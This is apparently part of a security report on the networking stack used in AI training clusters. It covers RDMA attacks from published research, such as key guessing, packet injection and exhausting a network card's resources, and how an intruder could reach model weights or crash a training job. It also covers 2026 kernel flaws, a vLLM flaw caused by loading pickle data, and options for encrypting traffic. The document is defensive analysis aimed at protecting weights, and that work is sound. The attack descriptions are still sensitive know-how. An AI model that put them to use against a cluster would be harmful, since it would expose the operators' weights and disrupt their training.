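Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that the card divides its capacity evenly among queue pairs. In a test with three victims that had six, three and one queue pairs, the victims started at 15.9, 7.96 and 2.66 Gb/s, or about 2.65 Gb/s per queue pair. A customer can therefore take a larger share by opening more queue pairs. But the attacker in the bandwidth test used less than 5 Gb/s, and attacker and victim together used much less than the original 26.61 Gb/s, so something other than bandwidth had run out. Kim and colleagues attribute the limit to the card's processing pipelines and its cache of pending requests.

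When Kim and colleagues limited the attacker's bandwidth to 4 Gb/s during the flood, the other containers still ran 73.4% below their normal speed. They propose a system called HT-Verbs that would monitor each container's operations and slow down abusive ones, but have not built it.

The experiment used two desktop-class servers, and the initial speed of 26.61 Gb/s is far below the 400 Gb/s maximum that BlueField-3 supports. The percentages may therefore differ on a full-speed training network.

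The increase in delay is relevant to whether newer cards still have the weakness behind Pythia. Kim and colleagues write that containers on a BlueField-3 share unpartitioned address and permission tables, so one requirement for such an attack is still met. They did not test whether an attacker could learn which pages a victim had used. Fetching one missing entry took about a microsecond in the *Pythia* experiments, so most of the 1,746 microseconds probably came from requests waiting in a queue. Kim and colleagues also report a rise in cache misses from 14% to 31%, but this is weaker evidence because they measured it with a Linux tool that normally counts misses in the processor's cache, not the card's.

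### What carries over to a cluster with one tenant

Most of these attackers are customers who share a network, server or card with their victim. An AI company that trains a large model often has the whole cluster to itself. If every machine belongs to one job and no outsider has an account, an attacker must first break in some other way before they can guess keys, inject packets or exhaust a card's resources.

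An intruder who has taken over a machine in the job may not need these attacks. In sharded data parallelism, each machine receives all the parameters during a training step, so the intruder can copy them as they arrive. The machine also holds valid remote keys for its partners, and with GPU-Initiated Networking those keys can give access to the training program's own memory.

Key guessing is more useful to an intruder when engineers split the model across machines without gathering it again. In a pipeline with eight stages, a machine may hold only an eighth of the weights, and a predictable key might let an intruder on that machine access memory on another machine it never normally communicates with. In NCCL's older design, a guessed key would give access only to a transfer buffer, but in Meta's library it could give access to the parameters themselves.

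Packet injection mainly threatens the integrity of the training run. An attacker could use it to change data in another machine's memory, but could not simply read weights, because the receiving card sends its replies to the victim's queue pair. Taranov and colleagues noted that their own queue pair never received any replies. A compromised member of the job can already do similar damage by sending false gradients, so injection is most useful to attackers with some access to the cluster but no part in the job, such as an intruder in a monitoring program that can use the network card.

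Such footholds are plausible even in a cluster with one tenant, because storage servers, login machines and smaller experiments may share the network with the main job. Operators can block many of these footholds by connecting only training machines to the training network and denying other programs access to its network cards.

Taranov and colleagues attacked NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets machines use solid-state drives in other machines, often over RDMA. An ordinary user on a machine connected to such a drive could bypass the file system's permissions, access the drive's blocks and manipulate the data stored there. Training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which contain all the model's weights. If a company stores checkpoints on these drives, the attack is relevant no matter how well the training job itself is isolated.

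Attacks that slow or break connections carry over easily to AI training if the attacker controls a machine on the network. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU waits for its neighbour, so a single connection slowed to 0.04 MB/s would effectively stop the whole job. Forged disconnect requests are less of a concern for NCCL's built-in InfiniBand transport because it sets up its queue pairs over its own TCP connections and does not use the RDMA connection manager. An attacker cannot exhaust a card's resources from another container if no other container uses the card.

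Timing leaks reveal little about most training, because the same transfers repeat at every step and anyone who knows the software can predict them. Mixture-of-experts models are a possible exception, since the destination of each token depends on the data. Page-level timing would not reveal the weights of these models, but it might reveal something about which experts are busy. Tsai and colleagues did not test this possibility.

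The lack of encryption matters as much with one tenant as with many, because someone who taps a cable can read the parameters instead of having to guess them.

### Replies from vendors and what has changed

When Tsai and colleagues reported *Pythia* to Mellanox, its engineers suggested giving each client its own protection domain. This stopped the attacks in tests, but on a server with many clients, using 256 domains cut throughput by 15% and raised latency by 21%. All the RDMA applications Tsai and colleagues knew of used a single domain for speed. Separate training processes normally create separate domains, so two jobs that share a card should already have this protection, but adding it between the members of one job would reduce performance.

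Other remedies in *Pythia* also have drawbacks. Larger memory pages only make the leak less precise. With 1 GB pages, the attacker could still tell which gigabyte the victim had used. Dividing the card's cache between connections would remove the leak, but Tsai and colleagues saw little incentive for vendors to do it because it would complicate the hardware and reduce performance.

Some card vendors responded to the report of exhausted connections by pointing to RDMA controllers, an existing Linux feature that lets an administrator limit how many RDMA resources each group of programs can use. Taranov and colleagues found that few administrators knew of the feature. These limits can also make a different attack easier, because a remote client that opens many connections to a server will use up a limited allowance sooner.

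Taranov presented the *NeVerMore* findings to the OpenFabrics Alliance, which supports the development of RDMA software, and to SNIA, which represents the storage industry. Taranov (2022) told SNIA that any user can create a connection manually and that packets do not identify the sending queue pair. Taranov asked the OpenFabrics Alliance for a change to the packet format, and for users to authenticate messages in their own applications.

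By 2022, most of the practical progress was in optional protection. Operators with suitable cards could turn on IPsec for RoCE to defend against forged packets from other machines. Queue pair numbers were still predictable on every card that Taranov and colleagues tested, three years after Tsai and Zhang had reported the same problem with memory keys. Kim and colleagues describe shared tables on BlueField-3, which show that vendors still had not separated users inside the card by 2025.

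Encrypting traffic or dividing the cache takes substantial resources, but other fixes would have little effect on performance. Taranov and colleagues estimate that identifying the sender would add only four bytes per packet, about 0.1% of a packet carrying 4,096 bytes. The connection manager could reject forged disconnect requests from ordinary users by checking one number that those packets already contain, as another Linux module for InfiniBand does. Compatibility is the larger obstacle to the new packet field, which would require a change to the InfiniBand standard and support from the cards at both ends of a connection.

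## How much code the stack contains and the flaws found in it up to 2026

A network card can follow the RDMA standard and still accept a forged packet. Programming mistakes are a separate risk, which grows with the amount of code. At SL4, RAND asks for a review of all the code that protects the weights, and the size of the stack determines whether that is realistic.

### The size of each layer

Debian, which packages free software for Linux, counts the lines of code in successive releases of rdma-core, the package that contains the verbs library, and lists the counts in *Index of /data/main/r/rdma-core*. The counting program, SLOCCount, leaves out blank lines and comments. An automated overview called *aws / aws-ofi-nccl* measures the plugin that connects NCCL to Amazon's cloud network.

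| Layer | Release | Lines of code | How the lines were counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL | 2.22.3 (2024) | 37,122 in C and C++ | Debian, whole source package |
| RCCL | 5.4.3 (2023) | 40,074 in C and C++ | Debian, whole source package |
| Amazon's network plugin | Code of 3 May 2025 | 16,941, plus 2,283 of tests | Automated overview, production code and tests apart |
| rdma-core | 61.0 (packaged for Debian 14) | 176,798 in C, plus 15,496 in Python | Debian, whole source package |
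| RDMA directory of the Linux kernel | All releases | No separate Debian figure | Debian counts the kernel as one package |
| mlx5, the kernel driver for NVIDIA's cards | All releases | No separate Debian figure | Debian counts the kernel as one package |
| Network card firmware | All releases | Unknown | The source is closed |

NCCL has 37,122 lines of code, which is few enough to read in full. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 186 hours, or less than five working weeks, to read NCCL and 884 hours, or 22 weeks, to read the C code in rdma-core. A security review could easily take ten times as long, but for NCCL that would still be only about a year of one person's work. However, as Hu and colleagues found, understanding NCCL's design is harder than reading its code.

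Adding these figures together doesn't give the total for any real cluster. A cluster normally uses either RCCL or NCCL, which share their core algorithms, according to *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020). Amazon's plugin relies on libfabric, a separate library that the plugin's count leaves out. The NCCL figure is also out of date. Debian's *nvidia-nccl* lists NCCL 2.22.3 in the stable version and 2.29.7 in the development branch.

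The range of what the kernel's RDMA code does gives a rough idea of its size. The RDMA directory, drivers/infiniband, contains the shared verbs code, a driver for each family of cards, software emulations of RDMA cards, and storage protocols that run over RDMA. The mlx5 driver, which covers ConnectX-4 and later cards, is split between this directory and the one for Ethernet drivers because the cards handle both RDMA and Ethernet.

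### Loaded code and reachable code

A training process loads rdma-core's verbs library and the driver that matches its card, so most of the package's 176,798 lines never enter its memory. The unused code includes user-space drivers for other manufacturers' cards, diagnostic tools, tests and a Python interface. The kernel also loads drivers as separate modules, and a host with only NVIDIA cards does not need Broadcom's driver.

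A process that uses NCCL loads the whole library. Even on a cluster that communicates over InfiniBand, the process has NCCL's code for ordinary TCP sockets in memory, and an environment variable can switch to it. The compiled library also contains separate GPU code for every supported generation of GPU. NVIDIA's *NCCL* explains how to build a smaller library for one generation only. An operator whose GPUs are all of one type can therefore remove some code today without losing speed, although this removes only extra compiled copies of functions and leaves the functions themselves in place.

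Of the code that a host has loaded, an attacker can exploit a flaw only in code that handles something the attacker controls.

| Attacker | Code that handles the attacker's input |
|---|---|
| Someone reading the network | None, as long as the attacker only listens |
| Another machine on the same network | Card firmware, the kernel's connection and storage modules if loaded, and any TCP ports that NCCL or PyTorch open |
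| Another user on the same machine | The kernel's control verbs, the card's driver, and the firmware |
| Someone who controls the host's software | The card's firmware, and the software and firmware of other machines in the job |

Most of the data NCCL receives is gradients, which give an attacker little to exploit because they are blocks of numbers to be added. Set-up messages are more promising because the receiver acts on the addresses, sizes and hardware descriptions they contain.

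Ordinary users may lack permission to open the device file for the RDMA card, but a training process always has it, because NCCL cannot use the card otherwise. An intruder who has taken over the training process, perhaps through a malicious plugin, can therefore try to exploit any flaw in the kernel's control verbs. The intruder can already reach the weights the process holds, but control of the kernel would also let them disable monitoring and reach everything else on the machine.

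### Why the code keeps growing

NVIDIA described the first version of NCCL as light-weight, with no dependencies beyond the usual C++ and CUDA libraries. The manual for version 2.0.5 lists five collective operations. The current manual has chapters on fault tolerance, quality of service and device-initiated communication, and describes functions that add or remove members of a running group.

The size of the compressed source archive is a rough measure of this growth. According to Debian's *Source Package*, it rose 25%, from 354.1 kB for NCCL 2.18.5 to 442.1 kB for 2.22.3. The C code in rdma-core grew more slowly, by 7% in total, from 164,822 lines in Debian 12 (2023) to 171,361 in Debian 13 (2025) and 176,798 in release 61.0.

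The growth of RCCL shows where new code comes from, and how misleading a raw total can be. An update to Ubuntu's RCCL package, recorded in Launchpad's *Merge ~bullwinkle-team/ubuntu/+source/rccl*, added 233,669 lines and removed 13,501. About 124,000 of the added lines are tables in XML, a text format for structured data, that spell out ready-made algorithms for particular groups of GPUs. Tests account for about 15,600 more, and the remainder includes documentation and build scripts. The new program code serves several purposes:

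- New GPUs bring new number formats. One file of 1,219 lines handles 8-bit floating-point numbers.
- AMD added a second way of running collective operations, MSCCL, which reads the XML tables. Its four main source files have 2,219 lines.
- Plugins written for old versions must still work. RCCL now supports five versions of the network plugin interface, with 701 lines of code to translate between them.
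- A monitoring service, in a directory called ras, has 6,777 lines. It helps operators find out which process in a large job has failed.
- The file that handles InfiniBand transfers grew by 1,385 lines, after subtracting those removed.

These figures come from a comparison of files, so unlike SLOCCount's they include comments and blank lines.

Some of the additions make training faster, and much of the rest is for compatibility, monitoring and fault recovery. An operator who controls every machine in a cluster could do without several of these additions. For example, an operator who also chooses the plugin needs only one version of the plugin interface. The monitoring service is harder to give up on a large cluster, where failures are frequent. It also increases what an attacker can reach more than any other addition does, because its processes exchange messages over the network and answer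 queries while the job runs.

Developers add features faster than they remove old ones. NCCL 2.23 alone introduced a new plugin interface for profiling, a variable that selects the configuration file, and handling for fatal InfiniBand errors. NVIDIA later added GPU-Initiated Networking.

### Two early flaws in the kernel's verbs code

Registering memory is one of the few RDMA steps that the kernel still controls, so a mistake there can undo the protection of everything that follows. CVE-2014-8159 (the flaw's number in a public catalogue) was a mistake in this step. A program registers a memory region by giving the kernel a starting address and a length, which the kernel adds to find the end. If the sum is larger than the largest 64-bit number, it wraps round to a small one. The kernel did not check for this and could miscalculate how much memory the program was registering. A local user with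 access to the RDMA device could exploit this to reach arbitrary physical memory and crash the machine or take it over.

CVE-2016-4565 was a flaw in how the verbs code received commands. Programs sent them with "write", the system call that normally stores data in a file, and the kernel put its reply at an address given in the command. An attacker could open the RDMA device and trick a more privileged program into writing to it as if it were an ordinary file. The kernel would then treat the data as commands and could overwrite its own memory with the reply. The fix makes the kernel reject a command unless the sending process has the same rights as the process that opened the device.

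Exploiting either flaw requires a local account and permission to open the device. Both flaws are in code that every RDMA card shares. Neither is in the fast path, so more thorough checks would have had almost no effect on training speed.

### Kernel fixes in 2026

Of the ten latest RDMA changes in Linux 7.0.14, all from June 2026, eight are fixes and two only move code, according to a mirror of the kernel's log, *kernel/linux.git/drivers/infiniband, branch v7.0.14* (2026). Four vulnerability databases describe seven more flaws from the same year. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) covers three, one each in mlx5, rxe and VMware's virtual RDMA device. The other four are described in Red Hat's *Bug 2516918 (CVE-2026-74395)* (2026), in *CVE-2026-64582* (2026) and *CVE-2026-80864* (2026) from OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source software, and in *CVE-2026-74345* from Averlon,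 a security company.

These 15 cases are only a sample of the year's total. Many are memory errors. In a use-after-free, code keeps using memory it has already released, which may now hold something else. In a double free, code releases the same memory twice. Attackers can sometimes use either error to take control of the kernel, but often the result is only a crash.

Seven cases are in the shared verbs code or in drivers for real cards.

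| Code | Mistake | Who can trigger it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: memory addresses | A 32-bit number overflows when the IOMMU produces a block of 4 GB or more | A program that registers that much memory, even by accident | The kernel computes wrong addresses for the card |
| Shared: permissions | The kernel does not recheck memory when a program makes a read-only region writable | A local user with access to the card | The card might write to memory that the program may only read |
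| Shared: processor number | The kernel accepts any number from the program | A local user with access to the card | It reads outside a table, and some test settings restart the machine |
| Shared: special rights | The kernel identifies a file that grants extra RDMA rights by its device number alone | A local user who finds another kind of device with the same number | The user might obtain those rights |
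| bnxt_re (Broadcom cards) | The driver shares a page of memory without clearing it | A local user with access to the card | The user can read 4,092 bytes of old kernel data |
| mlx5: receive queues | If the second of two queues fails, the driver frees the first but keeps using it | Anything that makes the second queue fail during set-up | Use-after-free and double free |
| mlx5: events (CVE-2026-74395) | Clean-up after a failed request uses fields that nothing has filled in | A local program, probably by naming an invalid file | The kernel follows a null pointer, which normally crashes the machine |

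The Broadcom flaw is easy to exploit because a program needs only a single call to read old kernel data, which could include secrets. The driver takes a 4,096-byte page from the kernel, writes 4 bytes to it and makes the whole page visible to the program without clearing the rest. Code elsewhere in the same file already cleared other pages correctly, and the fix replaces one function with another.

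The overflow at 4 GB affects only hosts with a translating IOMMU, which can map scattered pieces of memory into one continuous block of addresses for the card. On a server with a lot of memory, this block can be very large. The IOMMU blocks a wrong address unless it falls in memory already open to the card, such as a region that another program has registered. Operators who follow NVIDIA's advice for bare metal and set the IOMMU to pass-through are unlikely to encounter the bug. The safer, translating setting exposed operators to it, which suggests that developers test large RDMA registrations less thoroughly with that setting.

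Updates can also introduce flaws, as happened with the mlx5 queue error. NVD lists Linux 6.11 and later as affected, along with the older 6.6 branch from release 6.6.64 onwards. The error therefore reached that branch in a maintenance update, and operators who had avoided new kernels for stability received it anyway.

The other eight cases are in code that most training hosts can leave out.

| Code | Mistake | Who can trigger it | Effect |
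|---|---|---|---|
| iSER storage server | A login message of under 76 bytes produces a negative length | Another machine, without a password | The server crashes |
| SRP storage client | The client trusts a length sent by the server | A malicious storage server that the client has logged in to | The client can crash |
| rtrs, a transport for storage | Clean-up after a failed set-up uses freed memory | A failure during set-up | Use-after-free |
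| VMware's virtual RDMA device | Clean-up after a failed set-up frees a resource twice | A failure during set-up in a virtual machine | Double free |
| rxe (CVE-2026-64582) | One processor maps a queue while another destroys it | A local user | A crash, or rarely access to a freed page |
| rxe (CVE-2026-80864) | The driver replaces a table while another task reads it | A local user without special rights | A crash |
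| rxe: receive queues | Clean-up after a failed copy frees a queue twice | A local program that creates a queue | Double free |
| siw (CVE-2026-74345) | The driver uses a connection record after freeing it | A malformed connection request, probably from another machine | Use-after-free |

The two emulations, rxe for RoCE and siw for iWARP, let a machine with an ordinary Ethernet card use RDMA, and are useful mainly for testing. A training host with real RDMA cards needs neither, and an administrator has to create an emulated device before anyone can attack it. Operators can block both modules completely.

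Severity scores can therefore be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first in a training cluster. Averlon gives the siw flaw 9.8 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale, presumably because an attacker needs no account, but the flaw poses no risk to a host that never loads siw. OSV gives the rxe flaw CVE-2026-64582 a 7.8 but adds that the attacker has an extremely short window for reaching a freed page. The leak in Broadcom's driver deserves more attention on any host that has one of those cards. The same applies to flaws in Amazon's efa driver and Intel's irdma driver, which also serve physical cards.

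A host with NVIDIA cards and no RDMA storage has to load the code behind only six of these 15 flaws, four in shared code and two in mlx5. The storage flaws matter if a company keeps its checkpoints on RDMA storage. An iSER server is particularly exposed, because any machine that can start a login could crash it.

Five of the 15 mistakes are in code that cleans up after an error. Developers rarely see this code run, but an attacker can sometimes cause the error deliberately. The rxe double free happens when the kernel fails to copy a number into a program's memory, which the program can cause by supplying an invalid address.

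### Flaws in firmware and NVIDIA's drivers

NVIDIA gives much less detail about firmware flaws than kernel developers give about kernel flaws. In 2024 it disclosed CVE-2024-0105, saying that ConnectX firmware handled insufficient privileges improperly and that an attacker might cause a denial of service, tamper with data or obtain limited information. In 2025 it disclosed CVE-2025-23262, which allowed someone with local access to change a ConnectX card's configuration without proper authorisation.

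An operator cannot tell from either description whether an attacker could run code on the card. On a bare-metal host with the IOMMU in pass-through, running code there would give the attacker access to all of main memory, rather than just the ability to break a connection. Researchers can examine a kernel fix line by line, but for the firmware they have only the supplier's summary and the compiled file.

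On the driver side, the timing bug in nvidia-peermem described earlier belongs to the same family as the mlx5 errors.

### NCCL, RCCL and the code around them

Linux developers publish a full description with each fix, while NVIDIA and AMD decide which bugs in NCCL and RCCL to report as security flaws. NVIDIA's summary of NCCL 2.23 lists fixes for crashes and performance regressions among its minor changes. A crash may come from a harmless oversight or an exploitable memory error, and a short release note does not give enough detail to tell which. The number of CVEs for NCCL is therefore a poor measure of how many exploitable mistakes it contains.

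RCCL also lags behind NCCL, whose version numbers it follows. The RCCL manual that AMD (2026) published in May covers release 2.27.7, while NVIDIA had released NCCL 2.28 in 2025. AMD could copy an urgent fix sooner, without adopting the rest of the new NCCL version.

One serious flaw was in PyNcclPipe, a component of vLLM, and not in NCCL itself. vLLM runs trained language models for users. It can split the work between machines, which then have to exchange the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for the text it has already processed. PyNcclPipe sends this cache through NCCL and sends short control messages between the CPUs by other means.

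The control messages used pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Pickle data can contain an instruction to call any function when a program loads it, so loading untrusted data can run an attacker's code. Miggo, a security company, reproduces the advisory, which includes a working attack in which the attacker connects as the missing second member of a two-member group and sends an object that starts a command shell on the server. Three parties reported the flaw independently.

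vLLM's developers had intended only machines on a private network to connect, and users could specify a private address. PyTorch's TCPStore ignored it when listening. TCPStore is a small service through which processes find each other and share set-up information. It accepted connections on all the machine's network interfaces, including public ones, and used the specified address only when connecting as a client. PyTorch's developers replied that this was intentional. vLLM's developers then added a workaround that makes the service listen only on the private interface.

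The score of 9.8 in OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* (2025) applies only to users who combined PyNcclPipe with vLLM's older V0 engine. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates the flaw only moderate because Red Hat's products keep vLLM machines on an isolated network by default. OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) describes the same mistake in another part of vLLM, a message queue in version 0.6.2 that loaded pickle data directly from a socket.

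Training jobs don't use PyNcclPipe, but PyTorch jobs commonly use TCPStore. TCPStore can carry the identifier that serves as an NCCL group's password. PyTorch's developers warn that its distributed functions have no access control and send messages unencrypted, so an attacker who can reach TCPStore might read the identifier. PyTorch's functions for sending Python objects between members of a group also use pickle, and the developers warn in the manual against using them with untrusted data. In a training program that calls these functions, one compromised member could run code on the others.

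Fixing these problems with a safer format or a password would add almost nothing to training time, because control messages are small and infrequent. An operator can also block the ports with a firewall, since this traffic is ordinary TCP and still passes through the kernel.

### What a count of flaws leaves out

In February 2024, Linux developers began issuing CVE numbers themselves, and they now assign one to almost any fix that might affect security. Before then, most kernel fixes had no number. A rise in RDMA CVEs since 2024 therefore doesn't show that the code has become worse, and any difference between the kernel's and NCCL's CVE counts mostly reflects their different reporting policies.

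The number of known flaws also depends on how many people look for them. Anyone who develops for Linux can review its RDMA code, and several card makers do so routinely. Fewer outsiders study NCCL. In a TU Wien thesis, *Enhancing the Performance Analysis of NCCL GPU Collectives*, Cerar (2026) calls NCCL's behaviour inside the GPU largely unexplored, because existing tools observe only the calls that the CPU makes. Cerar had to modify NCCL's source to see the individual sends, receives and additions. The thesis is about performance, but someone looking for security flaws in the GPU code would face the same obstacle.

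Mistakes may go unnoticed for a long time even in code that many people can read. According to the developers' notes on the June fixes, the flaws in Broadcom's driver, the iSER server and the SRP client had been present since each component was added to Linux, which for SRP was in 2005. Two of the rxe flaws date from Linux 4.8, released in 2016. A state that collects zero-days could have known about any of these flaws for years.

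Automated tools now find many such mistakes. For five of the eight fixes in the June log, developers credit one:

| Fix | Tool credited |
|---|---|
| iSER server, login length | Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic |
| SRP client, length from server | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Shared code, special rights | Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches |
| Shared code, processor number | Smatch, a conventional program that checks code for known kinds of mistake |
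| rtrs, use of freed memory | A similar checking program that the fix's author is developing |

NVD also credits Sashiko in its record of the VMware flaw. The log lists Claude only as having assisted with the iSER and SRP fixes, so Claude may have found the mistakes, written the corrections or both. Eight fixes are too few to measure a trend, but they show that AI tools were helping to correct RDMA code in 2026, including mistakes that human reviewers had missed for more than a decade.

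Attackers can use similar tools, and each public fix shows them a flaw before operators have patched it. The note on the iSER flaw explains that a message under 76 bytes crashes the server and that no password is needed. The fix was written on 2 June 2026 and entered the stable 7.0 branch on 19 June. The Broadcom fix took 49 days, from 9 May to 27 June. Distributors then have to package the new kernel, and operators have to install it and usually restart their machines, which they may put off until a long training run ends. If AI helps attackers turn a published fix into a working attack faster, this delay becomes more dangerous.

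Operators can shorten the list of urgent fixes by not loading code they don't need. Those who have blocked siw, rxe and the RDMA storage modules can ignore most of the second table of kernel flaws. They can't leave out the network card's firmware, and outsiders looking for flaws in it, with or without AI, must work from the compiled code.

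## Encrypting traffic between machines and GPUs, 2020 to 2026

Fixing flaws in the communication stack does not protect traffic from someone who taps a cable. According to *Setup*, a chapter of NVIDIA's NCCL manual, the library does not encrypt network communication by default, and users are responsible for running it on a secure network.

NCCL can encrypt its TCP connections with TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures websites. To use this option, an operator builds NCCL with OpenSSL 3, a common encryption library, and gives every process in the job the same secret of at least 32 bytes. NCCL then derives fresh keys for each connection. If OpenSSL is missing or the secret is invalid, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* does not list the option among the new features, so it may be more recent.

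TLS covers NCCL's setup messages, its monitoring service and its slower transport over ordinary sockets, but not RDMA, NVLink, shared memory or plugins with their own transport. On a cluster with RDMA cards, gradients and parameters therefore still cross the network unencrypted, although the draft SL5 standard calls for encrypted interconnects.

The option is still useful because an outsider who obtains a group's identifier also needs the secret to join the group. A machine outside the job can no longer send malformed set-up messages to NCCL, though it can send them to OpenSSL, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. The application has to distribute the secret safely itself, and PyTorch's TCPStore would be a poor choice because it is unencrypted. The secret must also stay the same until the job ends, which may take months for a large model.

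### Why the processor cannot keep up

If NCCL encrypted its bulk data in software, the CPU would have to process every byte. The usual method is AES-GCM, which encrypts the data and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect changes. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured speed of 1.82 GB/s for AES-GCM on a CPU using OpenSSL, and cites NVIDIA's claim of 4 GB/s for its own software. The paper does not say how many cores either figure involves, so the calculation below assumes one.

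Eight 400-gigabit cards carry 8 × 50 = 400 GB/s in each direction. The machine must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives.

| Speed of one core | Cores needed to encrypt 400 GB/s | Cores needed to encrypt and decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82 GB/s | 220 | 440 |
| 4 GB/s | 100 | 200 |
| 8.3 GB/s | 48 | 96 |

NVIDIA's example server with eight H200 GPUs has 96 cores, so each core would need to encrypt or decrypt 8.3 GB/s and do nothing else. Recent processors with wider encryption instructions may come close. Providing enough memory bandwidth is harder. The GPU's data would go into main memory, the CPU would read it and write back an encrypted copy, and the network card would read that copy. Each byte would cross the memory bus four times, twice as often as when staging the data in main memory without encryption. At full speed in both directions, this would take 3,200 GB/s of memory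 bandwidth, minus any traffic the processor's caches avoid.

Few jobs load their links that heavily all the time. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, each GPU sends and receives just under 32 GB per step, so about 64 GB must be encrypted or decrypted. Twelve cores per GPU, at 4 GB/s each, would take 1.33 seconds, while the transfer itself takes 0.64 seconds. A step with ten seconds of computation could hide that delay if the cores had little else to do. Software encryption is therefore impractical for jobs that communicate heavily, but perhaps not for all jobs.

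A further difficulty with RDMA is that, in a one-sided write, the receiving card puts the data in memory before any software can check it. Taranov and colleagues raised this in arguing for a secure transport in the card. Software could refuse to use forged data afterwards, but it could not stop the card from accepting the packet. The problem is less severe in NCCL, whose proxy thread receives a notice after each chunk and could check the tag then, but a forged packet could still overwrite a buffer or break the connection.

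Network cards can already handle TLS encryption for TCP traffic. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed a protocol called SMT that uses this hardware for newer data-centre transports. SMT is designed for remote procedure calls, in which programs exchange requests and replies, and it runs in the Linux kernel, so it does not solve the problem of encrypting RDMA traffic.

### sRDMA and encryption in the card

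The idea of adding cryptography to the InfiniBand packet is old. In 2005 Manhee Lee and colleagues proposed replacing its 32-bit checksum with a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can compute. Taranov and colleagues went further in 2020 with sRDMA, which can authenticate the packet header, authenticate the whole packet, or also encrypt the data. An encrypted write works as follows:

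1. The application creates a secure queue pair and installs a secret key on the network card at each end.
2. The sending card encrypts the data, computes a tag over the data and the headers, and adds a 16-byte security header.
3. The receiving card checks the tag and discards the packet if it is wrong.
4. If the tag is right, the card decrypts the data and writes it to memory.

The card also has to reject a genuine packet that an attacker has recorded and sent again. A ConnectX-5 card can send 200 million packets per second, so the 24-bit sequence numbers can repeat after about 80 milliseconds. In sRDMA, each end keeps a 64-bit counter, which would take about 2,900 years to repeat at the same rate. The sender includes only the lowest 24 bits in each packet, and the receiver works out the rest from the order of the packets.

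Storing keys for many connections takes up scarce memory on the network card. Taranov and colleagues estimate that IPsec needs 32 bytes per connection and sRDMA needs 26. A variant of sRDMA stores one key per protection domain and derives each queue pair's key from it, so each connection needs only a 10-byte counter. However, anyone who steals the domain's key can derive all the others. sRDMA can also restrict access to an exact range of addresses, so knowing a 32-bit remote key is no longer enough to reach the memory.

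Taranov and colleagues report that the prototype reached the network's full speed and added less than 9% to latency. It ran on Broadcom Stingray PS225 cards, which each have eight ARM processor cores and encryption hardware. These cards are made for 25-gigabit links, so the result is weak evidence of how a 400-gigabit card would perform. In the July 2026 version of the BALBOA paper, Heer and colleagues argue that such cores cannot run complex applications even at 100 gigabits per second, because each packet has to move into the cores' memory and back.

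They put encryption in the path of the packets instead. Their reprogrammable card encrypts with AES at 100 gigabits per second, and the chip design could run fast enough for 200. The design that Heer and colleagues published in 2025 used ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals repetition. The 2026 version uses counter mode, which hides repetition but does not detect changes. An attacker can therefore flip a bit of the gradient by flipping the same bit of the encrypted data, unless some other check catches it.

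Operators cannot modify fixed-function commercial cards, but card makers can build in encryption, and some have. Heer and colleagues describe their additions as impossible on such cards, which is true only for operators.

### IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet

NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 Dx has offered IPsec for RoCE since 2020. The operating system manages the keys and sets the rules for each remote network address. IPsec stops forged packets from other machines, but the earlier injection tests showed that it does not stop those from another user of the same card. The extra header takes 32 bytes, or 0.8% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data, compared with 0.4% for sRDMA. More seriously, IPsec does not support native InfiniBand, which many training clusters use.

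On Ethernet, an operator can also use MACsec, which encrypts the traffic on each cable separately. This prevents someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, but every switch decrypts it and encrypts it again, so someone who has taken over a switch can still read it. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) puts AES encryption for RDMA in a programmable switch. This needs no new network cards, but it leaves the cable between each machine and the switch unprotected.

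Google took a different approach to the number of keys. In *1RMA* (2020), Singhvi and colleagues describe a network card for remote memory access that keeps no connections and has built-in operations for changing encryption keys. They blame many of RDMA's problems in shared data centres on its reliance on connections. In 2022 Google published PSP, an encryption protocol for network cards. The receiving card derives each packet's key from a master key and a number in the packet header, so it needs no table of keys, however many machines send to it. The sender obtains the derived key when the connection is set up. Whether an operator can use PSP for RDMA depends on the card.

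The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, published the first version of its specification in June 2025. The specification defines a new transport for AI clusters, with an optional security layer that encrypts and authenticates packets between network cards. The cards in a job can share a group key, from which they derive a key for each sender. This suits collective operations, where thousands of machines may exchange data, but an intruder who extracts the group key from one card can read the whole group's traffic.

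| Method | What encrypts the data | What one installed secret covers |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL's TLS option | CPU | All TCP connections of the job |
| sRDMA | Network card | One queue pair or one protection domain |
| IPsec for RoCE | Network card | All RDMA traffic between two addresses |
| PSP | Network card | All connections to the receiving card |
| Ultra Ethernet | Network card | All members of a group |

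In all four methods that encrypt in the card, data travels from GPU memory to the card unencrypted. The trusted computing base still includes the card's firmware, which handles both the data and the keys, and any host software that can read GPU memory or install keys.

### What a GPU TEE changes

NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a TEE. In NVIDIA's design, called Confidential Computing, the GPU driver and the customer's software run in a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's or AMD's processor hardware isolates from the host. The GPU has its own protected area. Only the inside of the CPU and GPU packages counts as safe, so any data that leaves a package, over PCIe or NVLink, needs encryption and a tag.

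Ring all-reduce requires many such transfers. At each summing step, a GPU decrypts the chunk it receives, adds its own numbers, and encrypts the result for the next GPU. It also has to decrypt and re-encrypt chunks that it only passes on, because each pair of neighbours has its own key. With n GPUs there are 2(n − 1) steps, each with one encryption and one decryption, so each GPU performs

2 × 2(n − 1) = 4(n − 1)

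cryptographic operations per all-reduce. That makes 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight.

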